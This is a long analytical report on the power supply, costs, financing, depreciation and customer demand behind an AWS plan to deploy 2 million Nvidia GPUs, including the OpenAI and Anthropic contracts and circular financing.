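### Pennsylvania, Indiana and Louisiana

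AWS hasn't said where the 2 million GPUs will go. A few large sites show how AWS obtains power, though any of them may house Trainium chips instead.

Amazon plans to spend $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania and said the investment would also improve the electric grid and support nuclear energy. One campus is next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which belongs mostly to Talen Energy. AWS bought the campus in 2024 and meant to draw electricity directly from the plant. This would have avoided much of the wait for a grid connection, but other utilities objected that AWS would still depend on the grid without paying its share of the cost.

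In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, rejected an increase in the direct supply. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon signed a different contract, for up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042. The power goes through the grid, so AWS pays transmission charges like other large customers. In the middle mix, 1,920 megawatts would run about 520,000 GPUs, or a quarter of the plan. But Talen has until 2032 to reach the full amount. The plant was also already supplying other customers, so other suppliers have to replace whatever power AWS takes.

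In November 2025, Amazon announced a $15 billion investment in northern Indiana that includes 2.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, enough for about 650,000 GPUs. The local utility, NIPSCO, plans to supply it mainly from two large new gas plants, with batteries alongside. Amazon agreed to pay for the new plants and lines, and NIPSCO estimated that the deal would save its other customers about $1 billion over 15 years. The arrangement adds more electricity to the grid than the one in Pennsylvania, but it also ties the data centers to gas for decades.

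Amazon's newest large data center project is in northwest Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Selects Louisiana for $12 Billion Data Center Campuses* describes the original $12 billion plan, which grew to $18 billion when Amazon added a campus in Shreveport. The developer STACK Infrastructure owns the campuses and is building them for Amazon. STACK raised its estimate of construction jobs from 1,500 to 2,250, in line with the increase in spending, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*. Working with a developer lets Amazon run more building projects at once, but the campuses still need a utility to supply their electricity.

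AWS said in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for AI and supercomputing in its government regions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The 100,000 GPUs in the government part of the August agreement would need about 0.4 gigawatts, well within that capacity.

Amazon is also investing in small nuclear reactors. In 2024 it led a $500 million funding round for the reactor designer X-energy, with a goal of more than 5 gigawatts of new projects by 2039. The first project, in Washington state, isn't due to produce electricity until the 2030s, which is too late for these GPUs, though it may well power their replacements.

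### Household bills, emissions and water

Opposition to data centers has grown enough that Amazon addressed it at its own conference in December (Moore, 2026, *'We are part of a community'*). Much of the argument is about who pays for the electricity system.

Amazon says that data centers "should fully pay for their own energy infrastructure costs" and that its own already do. In 2026 it signed the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits companies to strengthen the grid and protect other customers from cost increases that come with data center growth. It repeated the commitment in a letter to a state governor in June. Regulators can check fairly well whether Amazon pays its costs for a particular substation or power line, because the utility knows what the equipment cost and whom it serves.

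Protecting other customers from a higher market price for power is much harder than protecting them from the cost of Amazon's lines and transformers. When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for everyone, including households far from any data center. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. Its independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the cost of three recent auctions, almost half the total, to existing and expected data centers. Amazon could pay for every line and transformer it uses and still contribute to that increase. To offset it, Amazon would have to get as much new generation built as it consumes, as it has agreed to do in Indiana.

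Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer that uses spare capacity helps pay them. However, that period mostly came before the current shortage. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were then paying their fair share, but that rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The two findings are compatible because the first data centers in a region can lower everyone's costs, while later ones force it to build expensive new plants. A plan for 7.4 gigawatts in two years, while several other companies are building on the same scale, seems much more likely to require new plants than to lower costs.

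The GPUs' estimated emissions depend on the accounting method. If the GPUs used average U.S. grid power, their 45 terawatt-hours would cause about 17 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is about a quarter of the 68 million tons Amazon reported for the entire company in 2024, including deliveries and the manufacture of its own products. Amazon would report far less, because it counts its purchases of wind, solar and other carbon-free power against its consumption, and over a year it buys enough to match the electricity it uses. Critics object that solar power bought at noon in one state doesn't run a data center at midnight in another. Amazon replies that its contracts finance projects that might not otherwise exist. Both points are sound, but Amazon's purchases elsewhere won't stop the gas plants in Indiana from emitting carbon dioxide.

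On-site water use is a smaller problem than the public debate suggests. Amazon reported using 0.15 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2024. At that rate, the GPUs would need about 6 billion liters (1.6 billion gallons) a year. That is modest for a fleet spread over many regions, though a single large campus can strain a small town's supply in a dry summer.

Power plants use far more water than the data centers themselves, because many make steam and evaporate water to cool it, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose water to the air. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that generating electricity for U.S. data centers uses about 4.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, powering the GPUs would use around 200 billion liters a year, over 30 times what the data centers would use directly. Wind and solar power need almost no water, so Amazon's choice of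 electricity supplier will affect water use more than its choice of cooling system.

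## What the chips cost and how Amazon pays for them

Neither company has disclosed the price of the 2 million GPUs. Nvidia's figures for its revenue per gigawatt suggest that AWS would pay Nvidia about $227 billion and that complete data centers for the GPUs would cost about $340 billion. Amazon already spends more on buildings and equipment than its business brings in, and it borrows to help cover the difference.

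### An estimate from Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its racks, and large customers negotiate in private. Outsiders also can't work out a price by dividing sales by units. Blackwood (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia didn't report how many Vera Rubin systems it had shipped or their average price.

On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the company can earn roughly $18 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity with Hopper, $25 billion with its successor, Blackwell, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang, then chief executive, said a whole data center costs about $60 billion per gigawatt. With Vera Rubin, the remaining $20 billion presumably pays for land, buildings, power equipment, cooling and other companies' hardware.

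The table applies the two current rates to the quick power estimate of 5.7 gigawatts (5.67 before rounding).

| | Per gigawatt | For 2 million GPUs | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment, at the Vera Rubin rate | $40 billion | $227 billion | $113,000 |
| The whole data center | $60 billion | $340 billion | $170,000 |

The $113,000 covers a GPU and its share of the CPUs, links and network switches that Nvidia sells with it. At that rate, a 72-GPU rack and its network equipment would cost about $8.2 million.

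These are round numbers that executives gave from memory or in prepared remarks. But later on the same call, Huang spoke of "$50 billion data centers", which would lower the total for complete sites to $283 billion. The choice of power estimate matters more. At 7.4 gigawatts, the fuller estimate, the original rates give $296 billion for Nvidia and $444 billion for complete sites. The lower power estimate fits these rates better because Nvidia supplied both the revenue per gigawatt and the number of GPUs per gigawatt, and probably measured gigawatts the same way for both.

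### Why the bill could be lower or higher

Some of the 2 million GPUs will be Blackwell Ultra chips, which cost less than Rubin chips. Nvidia earns $25 billion per gigawatt from the Blackwell Ultra generation, and each GPU needs only about 2.4 kilowatts, so the equipment costs roughly $59,000 per GPU. Every 200,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs that AWS takes in place of Rubin would cut the total by about $11 billion. If Blackwell Ultra chips made up half the order, the total would be about $172 billion.

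AWS also won't buy everything in Kress's $40 billion. She was describing an opportunity, and her list included Nvidia's scale-out network equipment and a specialized inference processor from Groq, a chip company Nvidia has partnered with. AWS has its own scale-out network, and Huang said most data centers would do without the Groq hardware. If AWS left out a tenth of the list, Nvidia would earn $23 billion less. Amazon would save less than that because it would have to pay for the network equipment it used instead. Amazon is probably also large enough to negotiate a discount.

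Rubin Ultra could raise the cost. The planned chip needs more power than a Rubin, and Huang said revenue per gigawatt would rise again after Vera Rubin, though he gave no figure. A large share of Rubin Ultra chips would therefore increase both the number of gigawatts and the price of each.

Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. She attributed much of the scarcity to the AI buildout. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes, and they also make the ordinary memory in servers and phones. A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so moving production to HBM leaves less ordinary memory. The shortage raises what Amazon pays for Nvidia's GPUs, its own Trainium chips and its ordinary servers.

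Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, gives some idea of the increase. The margin was 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so a product that sold for $100 cost Nvidia $25 to make. According to NVIDIA, the margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October, higher than Kress had forecast. But Nvidia expected 71% to 72% in the following quarter, secwatch.observer reported. In the middle of that range, a $100 product costs $28.50 to make, 14% more than in the quarter to July.

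Nvidia's price increases take effect in the quarter that begins on February 1, 2027, a month after the plan starts on Amazon's schedule. Kress expected Nvidia's margin to settle at 72% to 73% after the increases, so the company seems to be passing on only part of its extra costs. She didn't say how large the increases were. Each 10% increase would add $23 billion to the AWS bill, unless Kress had already included the new prices in her $40 billion figure.

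### A check against Nvidia's sales

On Kress's schedule, Nvidia delivers the GPUs over eight quarters, which spreads the $227 billion to about $28 billion a quarter if deliveries are even. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of equipment to all hyperscalers in the quarter to October 2026. If those sales stayed at that level, AWS alone would account for 47% of them. That share is hard to believe because Microsoft, Google and Meta are also buying on a huge scale.

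Sales are growing quickly, though. Hyperscale revenue over the eight quarters could total about $700 billion, and the AWS plan would account for almost a third of that. This estimate assumes that hyperscale revenue rises by 12% in the quarter to January, in line with Nvidia's forecast for the whole company, then by 75% in fiscal 2028, and stays at that year's quarterly average for the first half of fiscal 2029.

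A third of Nvidia's hyperscale sales is possible but still high. Amazon accounts for a little over a quarter of the capital expenditure that Nvidia expects from the five largest hyperscalers in 2026, and it spends part of that on Trainium, warehouses and satellites. AWS is also receiving GPUs from the March plan, which could bring its share of Nvidia's hyperscale sales to around 40%. Either those sales will grow faster than this calculation assumes, or AWS will pay less than $227 billion. The $296 billion estimate therefore looks unlikely, and the order seems to include a fair number of Blackwell Ultra chips or a good discount.

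### What Amazon spends

Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. That is 72% more than the $128 billion it spent in 2025, and 10% more than it planned in February, according to D'Innocenzio. The total also covers robots and satellites, but most of the money goes to AWS. For 2027, Jassy has promised only "meaningfully more" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He also said Amazon had planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters, a period that covers nearly all of the Nvidia plan.

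Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $53.1 billion in the second, according to *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Four times the third-quarter figure, about $304 billion, probably overstates Amazon's annual pace, because its forecast for the year leaves $91 billion for the first and fourth quarters together. If it spent at least its 2025 quarterly average of $32 billion in the first quarter, the forecast leaves at most about $59 billion for the fourth.

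The Nvidia plan's share of Amazon's capital expenditure depends on how fast that spending grows. If Amazon spent $220 billion in both 2027 and 2028, Nvidia's $227 billion would be 52% of the total. If spending rose in 2027 by the 62% that Nvidia expects for the largest hyperscalers, then stayed level, the share would be 32%. Jassy has ruled out flat spending in 2027, so a share between a third and 45% seems most likely. Complete data centers, at $340 billion, would take about half to two-thirds of the total, but some of that cost will never appear as capital expenditure because Amazon rents many of its buildings. At the end of 2025 it had signed leases worth $96.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its annual report.

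The same note may eventually help show how binding the Nvidia plan is. At the end of 2025, Amazon reported $84.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, which exclude ordinary open orders because Amazon can generally cancel those. Both Nvidia plans came later. If the figure rises by $100 billion or more in the next annual report, due in early 2027, Amazon has probably made a firm commitment to buy chips. If it barely changes, much of the Nvidia plan may consist of orders that Amazon could still cancel.

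### More going out than coming in

Operating cash flow is the cash a company generates after paying everyday costs such as wages and electricity. Free cash flow is what remains after the company also pays for property and equipment. The table compares Amazon's latest figures with those in Amazon's (2026) first-quarter and second-quarter results.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
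|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $14.8 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's business is bringing in more cash than ever, but its spending on equipment is growing much faster. If operating cash flow grew another 29%, as it did in the latest year, it would reach about $217 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. That is slightly less than Amazon is spending on equipment in 2026, and Jassy plans to spend more in 2027, so free cash flow will probably stay negative for most of the first year of the Nvidia plan.

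Amazon's net income makes its finances look stronger. It was $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from the rising value of Amazon's investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't use that gain to pay Nvidia unless it sells some of the investment or borrows against it. Operating income is a better measure of the business because it excludes such gains. It reached $28.1 billion in the third quarter, including $17.8 billion from AWS.

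Amazon tells worried investors that it has been through this before. In his April 2026 shareholder letter, Jassy recalled that AWS's early growth had also raised capital expenditure and reduced free cash flow. Amazon recounted that a senior leader asked at a 2014 planning meeting why the company was in the business at all. AWS now earns more than half of Amazon's operating income, but at the time it was a small part of a company that could have absorbed its failure. The present buildout costs more than all of Amazon's operating cash flow, and much of the money goes on chips, which last a few years, whereas buildings last for decades.

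Amazon has made up part of the difference by borrowing. In June 2026 it sold C$14 billion (about $10 billion) of bonds, a record for a bond sale in Canadian dollars (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). A month later it set out to raise at least $25 billion more (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). In September it raised £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion) from its first bonds in British pounds (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*). In December it priced another $13 billion. The four sales come to about $54 billion, compared with the $68 billion it owed on bonds at the end of 2025.

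The December bonds are convertible, so buyers can exchange them for Amazon shares under certain conditions. In return, buyers accept interest of only 0.75% a year, so Amazon pays less than $100 million a year on the $13 billion. The initial conversion price is about $341, or 30% above the share price on the day of the sale. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company if buyers converted, and Amazon planned to spend $1.39 billion on contracts to limit that effect, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Amazon said it might use the money for capital expenditure, acquisitions or repaying debt, among other purposes, so the bonds can't be traced to particular GPUs (Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering*, 2026).

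Lenders don't seem worried. They offered more than £12 billion for the sterling bonds, nearly three times what Amazon took, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026). Even at 5% on all $54 billion, annual interest would be $2.7 billion, less than 2% of operating cash flow. Shareholders have more to lose, because they get paid only if the data centers earn a good return. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day of its October results, although AWS had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years.

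Nvidia has also given some customers longer to pay, and Amazon may be one of them. Nvidia's average wait for payment had reached 60 days by July. Longer terms would delay Amazon's cash payments by some months without reducing them.

### How long a GPU stays useful

Amazon pays for a GPU once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years they expect the chip to be useful. This yearly charge, called depreciation, doesn't change how much cash Amazon spends, but it can greatly change reported profit.

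A GPU that costs $113,000, including its share of the rack and network, might bring in $40,000 a year in rental income after electricity, staff and other running costs. The $40,000 is only an illustration, since AWS doesn't publish earnings per chip.

| Expected life | Depreciation per GPU per year | Profit per GPU per year | Depreciation on 2 million GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $28,300 | $11,700 | $57 billion |
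| Five years | $22,700 | $17,300 | $45 billion |
| Six years | $18,900 | $21,100 | $38 billion |

The same chip with the same customers earns almost twice as much profit per year when it is depreciated over six years instead of four. Across the whole plan, the difference is $19 billion a year, or about a quarter of AWS's annualized third-quarter operating income. The total cost is the same on both schedules. On the four-year schedule, a GPU that still works in its fifth and sixth years has no depreciation left, so profit in those years is higher.

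Overestimating the GPU's useful life is the riskier mistake. If Amazon assumed six years and retired the GPU after four, it would still have a third of the cost, nearly $38,000, on its books and would have to record that as a loss. Investors would then learn that the profits reported earlier had been too high.

Amazon has changed its estimate of how long its servers last twice in recent years. At the start of 2024 it raised the estimate from five years to six, which added two percentage points to AWS's operating margin in the third quarter, according to Fortune (2024). At the start of 2025 it went back to five years for some servers and network equipment. It cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and the change added $1.4 billion to its costs in 2025, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report. Amazon didn't say which machines it meant,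 but its reason suggests that they include AI servers, so five years is the best guess for the new GPUs. Meta lengthened its estimate for servers to five and a half years in the same month.

Skeptics think even a five-year useful life is too long. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* argued that GPUs are not long-lasting assets and might even be called "perishable". Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the U.S. housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were understating depreciation by assuming long lives for chips with a product cycle of two or three years.

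But an old chip can still earn money after a new one comes out. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Rubin GPU and its supporting equipment would use about $1,600 of electricity a year. Once AWS has paid for the chip, it can cut the rent steeply and still make money, perhaps from smaller models that don't need the latest hardware. Kress said in November 2025 that customers were still fully using A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Huang argued in August that Nvidia's chips last longer than specialized ones because they can run any kind of model, so owners can move them to new work. Both executives have an interest in saying the chips last, since a longer life makes them look cheaper, but the A100's continued use is evidence that a GPU can stay in demand for five years.

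That evidence comes from a shortage, however, and customers will rent old GPUs while they can't get enough new ones. Limited power capacity is a better argument for a short life than electricity bills are. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt-hour, so if a site has no spare power, AWS may want to replace old racks that still work. A five-year life looks reasonable if demand stays strong, but it would probably be too long if supply caught up and rents fell sharply. Nvidia expects the shortage to last until at least January 2028, so the five-year life may first be tested when the GPUs in this plan are still fairly new.

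At the end of the August call, Huang said he had heard that data centers now earned back their cost in less than a year. If that were typical, the length of depreciation would hardly matter, but Amazon's results don't support it. In the year to September 2026, AWS's annual revenue rate grew by about $52 billion, to $184 billion, while Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. The added revenue was about a quarter of the spending, before any running costs. This comparison understates AWS's return, because some of the money went on warehouses, long-lived buildings and machines that weren't running yet. Some GPUs in high demand may pay for themselves within a year, but Amazon's investment as a whole is taking much longer.

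### Hyperscaler spending and the U.S. economy

The other large cloud companies are also spending heavily. In August, Kress said that the five largest hyperscalers would probably spend nearly $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The expected total for 2026 had been roughly $600 billion nine months earlier, in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia benefits when investors believe such forecasts, but Morgan Stanley's September forecast was similar, at $1.2 trillion for cloud spending worldwide in 2027.

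At about $113 billion a year, Nvidia's share of the AWS plan would be nearly 9% of the $1.3 trillion in spending by the largest hyperscalers. Complete data centers for the GPUs would be about 13%. AWS's competitors need the same memory, transformers and electricians, which is another reason to expect costs to rise before the plan ends.

The direct effect on U.S. GDP is probably smaller than these totals, because GDP measures what a country produces and much of the equipment comes from abroad. Amazon's purchase of an imported server counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import. Construction and electrical work add to GDP directly, but about two-thirds of the AWS plan's estimated cost is for Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia relies heavily on chip factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea, so much of the spending will probably count as imports.

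## Who will use the capacity

Amazon and Nvidia said in August that they had expanded their plan because demand had exceeded expectations. They haven't published those expectations, so outsiders can't check the claim directly. But AWS's sales have grown much faster since the first GPU plan in March, and some of the largest buyers are known from its contracts.

### Sales, backlog and shortages

The table shows AWS's growth and its backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted for and AWS has not yet delivered.

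| Quarter | Sales growth from a year earlier | Backlog at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 20% | $200 billion |
| October to December 2025 | 24% | $244 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 28% | $364 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 37% | $496 billion |
| July to September 2026 | 39% | $578 billion |

Most of the growth rates come from Amazon's quarterly results (2026). The first backlog figure is from Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. The last two are from Chen (2026), *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, and 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

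Sales growth measures what customers have already used and paid for across all of AWS, not just AI. Growth rose from 28% to 37% in the quarter after the companies announced the first million GPUs, which is consistent with their claim. During a shortage, sales also depend on how quickly AWS can install equipment, so they may understate demand. AWS's third-quarter sales were only 1.3% above analysts' forecasts, according to 鲍, so by October the acceleration was no longer much of a surprise.

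The backlog looks further ahead, but one large contract can change it overnight, and the customer may not use the service for years.

In July, Jassy told investors that AWS wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027, Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By October, Jassy could see very large deals stretching into 2029, Millward reported. These statements are the weakest evidence, because a seller has an incentive to describe its product as scarce, and a shortage at one price can disappear at a higher one.

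Amazon decided in July to spend $20 billion more in 2026. Millward attributed the increase to higher prices for memory and other components, so Amazon was mostly paying more for what it had already planned to buy, and the increase is little further evidence of unexpected demand.

Jassy also expects AWS sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS sells about $176 billion in 2026, that works out to roughly $590 billion in 2027 and 2028 combined. The backlog is almost as large, but some of its contracts run for up to ten years. If AWS delivered the backlog evenly over five years, it would bring in about $116 billion a year, less than half of what Jassy's forecast implies for 2027. The rest would have to come from pay-as-you-go customers, renewals and new contracts.

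### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have signed the largest AWS contracts with a publicly known value.

| Contract | Value | Length | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $100 billion more | Eight years | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 |
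| Anthropic, April 2026 | More than $100 billion | Ten years | Up to 5 gigawatts, on Trainium2 and later versions |

The three contracts are worth at least $238 billion, about 41% of the backlog. AWS has already delivered some of the service, which lowers the share a little. On the other hand, Amazon listed OpenAI in October among the customers that had recently signed new AWS agreements, but did not give the value of OpenAI's agreement.

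The three contracts also account for 63% of the backlog's $378 billion growth in a year. Each of the first three increases in the table came in a quarter when one of the labs signed a contract. The backlog grew by another $82 billion in the latest quarter, although neither lab announced a contract of known value. Either AWS's other customers are committing to much more than they used to, or OpenAI's new agreement is large.

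None of this shows who will use the 2 million GPUs. Only OpenAI's first contract is specifically for Nvidia chips, and AWS aimed to have all of that capacity in place by the end of 2026. Under Amazon's schedule, the new plan starts after that. The other two contracts are mainly for Trainium. OpenAI has the option to expand its use of Nvidia GPUs on AWS in 2027 and beyond, and may well do so, but the published contracts don't require it.

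### Enterprises, startups and Amazon itself

The government data centers will take 100,000 of the 2 million GPUs, or 5%. AWS hasn't said how it will divide the rest, and it hasn't named the customers for a large part of it.

Established companies are probably the most important group. Many of them use Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from many developers and charges by use. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock grew nearly sevenfold in a year, and the number of tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold, according to Amazon. Amazon gave no starting figures, and token counts can rise much faster than revenue when prices fall. Jassy called Bedrock a multibillion-dollar service and said that inference, the running of finished models, brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, Millward reported. That revenue is better evidence of practical use than spending on training would be.

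Some of Bedrock's customers are also the labs' customers, though, because Bedrock offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, both AWS and Anthropic earn money. Jassy expects six to eight models to be good enough for most work within two or three years, and he expects most customers to use several. If he is right, AWS could lose one lab's business and still keep the customers who switch to another model on Bedrock.

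Startups are growing quickly too, but much of their money comes from investors. Kress said on NVIDIA's August call that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI companies worldwide in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes to computing. That would be $280 billion, more than three times AWS's sales in the same six months. The total includes the labs' own fundraising, so much of it overlaps with the contracts above. Kress also said that nearly 20 young AI companies had annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 two quarters earlier. If investors became more cautious, these companies could keep renting GPUs, but many smaller ones would have to cut back.

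Amazon also uses its data centers for its own products and operations. More than 400 million people used its AI shopping assistant in the past year, and the number of interactions grew nearly sixfold. Amazon also trains its own models and runs software for its warehouse robots. AWS's reported sales exclude this internal use, and Amazon doesn't publish how many GPUs it keeps for itself.

### How circular financing works

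In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The money can also pass through a cloud company. Suppose Nvidia buys $1 billion of new shares in an AI lab. The lab pays the $1 billion to AWS to rent GPUs, and AWS spends $600 million of it on more GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia reports $600 million in sales and AWS reports $1 billion, although all the money came from Nvidia.

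The sales are real, because the lab receives computing power and Nvidia owns shares that may become very valuable. But they are weak evidence of what the lab's own customers will pay. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if the lab fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and future sales, and AWS is left with GPUs it bought for the lab.

The actual flows are larger and less tidy.

| Investor and lab | Invested or promised | What the lab has agreed to buy |
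|---|---|---|
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion, and $35 billion more if OpenAI meets certain conditions | $138 billion of AWS services |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $13 billion by April 2026, and up to $20 billion more | More than $100 billion of AWS services |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion | About 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, existing and planned |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services that run on Nvidia equipment |

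AWS's purchases from Nvidia, estimated at $227 billion for the August plan, complete a circular flow of money. Amazon also gains when a lab in which it owns shares succeeds, as it did from Anthropic in the second quarter.

Amazon's investments in the two labs could reach $83 billion, about 35% of what the labs have agreed to pay AWS. Nvidia has invested at most a tenth of the $300 billion to $480 billion that OpenAI's 12 gigawatts are worth at Nvidia's own rates of $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. Over the full contracts, the labs therefore need to find most of the money elsewhere. In the early years, however, the investments could cover a larger share. OpenAI's two AWS contracts average about $18 billion a year, so Amazon's first $15 billion could cover most of a typical year's payments.

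Besides buying shares in AI labs, Nvidia is using its own credit to back the financing of nearly 2 gigawatts of equipment for one lab that Kress didn't name, so lenders rely partly on Nvidia's ability to pay. It has also set up partnerships with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. This spreads the risk to pension funds and others who may know much less about the labs than Nvidia does.

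### The case against the buildout

Skeptics argue that the whole industry now depends on a few labs that can pay their bills only while investors keep funding them. Two customers account for around two-fifths of the backlog, which supports part of their argument. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) also points out that Anthropic owes its suppliers billions of dollars for computing power, while its own customers can leave at any time. If those customers left for a cheaper model, Anthropic would still have to pay for the capacity and might not be able to honor its contract with AWS.

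In a well-known precedent from the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment such as Lucent lent money to new telecom companies, which used it to buy the equipment. The sales looked like strong demand until investors stopped funding the telecom companies around 2000. Many of these companies went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost the loans and the customers.

AWS would find it hard to cut capacity quickly because most of it is owned or on long leases, as Jassy said in October. That is cheaper than renting from other operators when the machines are busy, but AWS has to keep paying when they aren't. OpenAI and Anthropic are also designing their own chips, as an analyst reminded Huang on the August call, so even successful labs could end up needing fewer Nvidia GPUs.

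Kress raised the charge of circular financing herself on that call. She said Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs, a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. She said customer use of the labs' services was "skyrocketing" and that the labs were short of computing power rather than customers. She considered Nvidia's risk limited because it could redeploy the equipment to other customers. She expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business in the following year, and the rest to come from customers that have strong credit or the backing of a company that does.

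Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*, called Nvidia's August results the "toughest rebuttal yet" to skeptics, because roughly half of its data center sales now came from buyers other than the technology giants. That overstates how independent those buyers are, since they include neoclouds, which rent GPUs to AI labs and even to hyperscalers. AWS has excellent credit, but when it buys GPUs for a lab, Nvidia's sale still depends indirectly on that lab. Nvidia's exposure to AI labs could therefore be greater than a quarter.

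### Can the labs pay?

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI said in March that it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Both are probably earning considerably more now, but neither Kress nor Huang gave revenue figures for the labs in August.

Even on the spring figures, Anthropic could afford its AWS contract, which averages a little over $10 billion a year. OpenAI's AWS payments would take about three-quarters of its revenue. OpenAI also signed a contract with Oracle in 2025, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, or about $60 billion a year. To pay for both from revenue, OpenAI would have to more than triple its revenue from the March level and spend nothing on anything else. Its revenue may grow that much, but until then it depends on investors and lenders.

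Revenue on this scale is a major difference between the labs and the telecom companies of the 1990s, many of which had few paying customers. It weakens the claim that the labs are paying their suppliers only with the suppliers' own money, but it doesn't show that the labs are profitable. Huang said that their margins were "fantastic" but didn't say whether he was including the cost of training new models, one of their largest expenses.

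### Could someone else use the GPUs?

Nvidia's argument about redeployment works well if one lab fails and the others keep growing. It is weaker if all the labs Nvidia supports stop buying in fiscal 2028. On Nvidia's latest forecast, it will deliver $175 worth of products for every $200 customers want. If those labs stopped buying, a quarter of its sales, or about $44 of that $175, would need new buyers. Customers already waiting could take $25, leaving $19, or 11% of Nvidia's output, with no buyer at current prices. The surplus could be larger, because customers often order more than they need during a shortage, and the collapse of several labs would make other buyers more careful.

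Rental prices are the best independent check on demand because they reflect what customers will pay to use a GPU now. In the week to November 28, 2026, a Blackwell GPU (B200) rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% from a week earlier, and a Blackwell Ultra (B300) for $10.85, down 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These are implied prices, so actual contracts may differ, and large customers usually pay less. A one-week fall is also too short to show a trend. Blackwell Ultra rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's November call.

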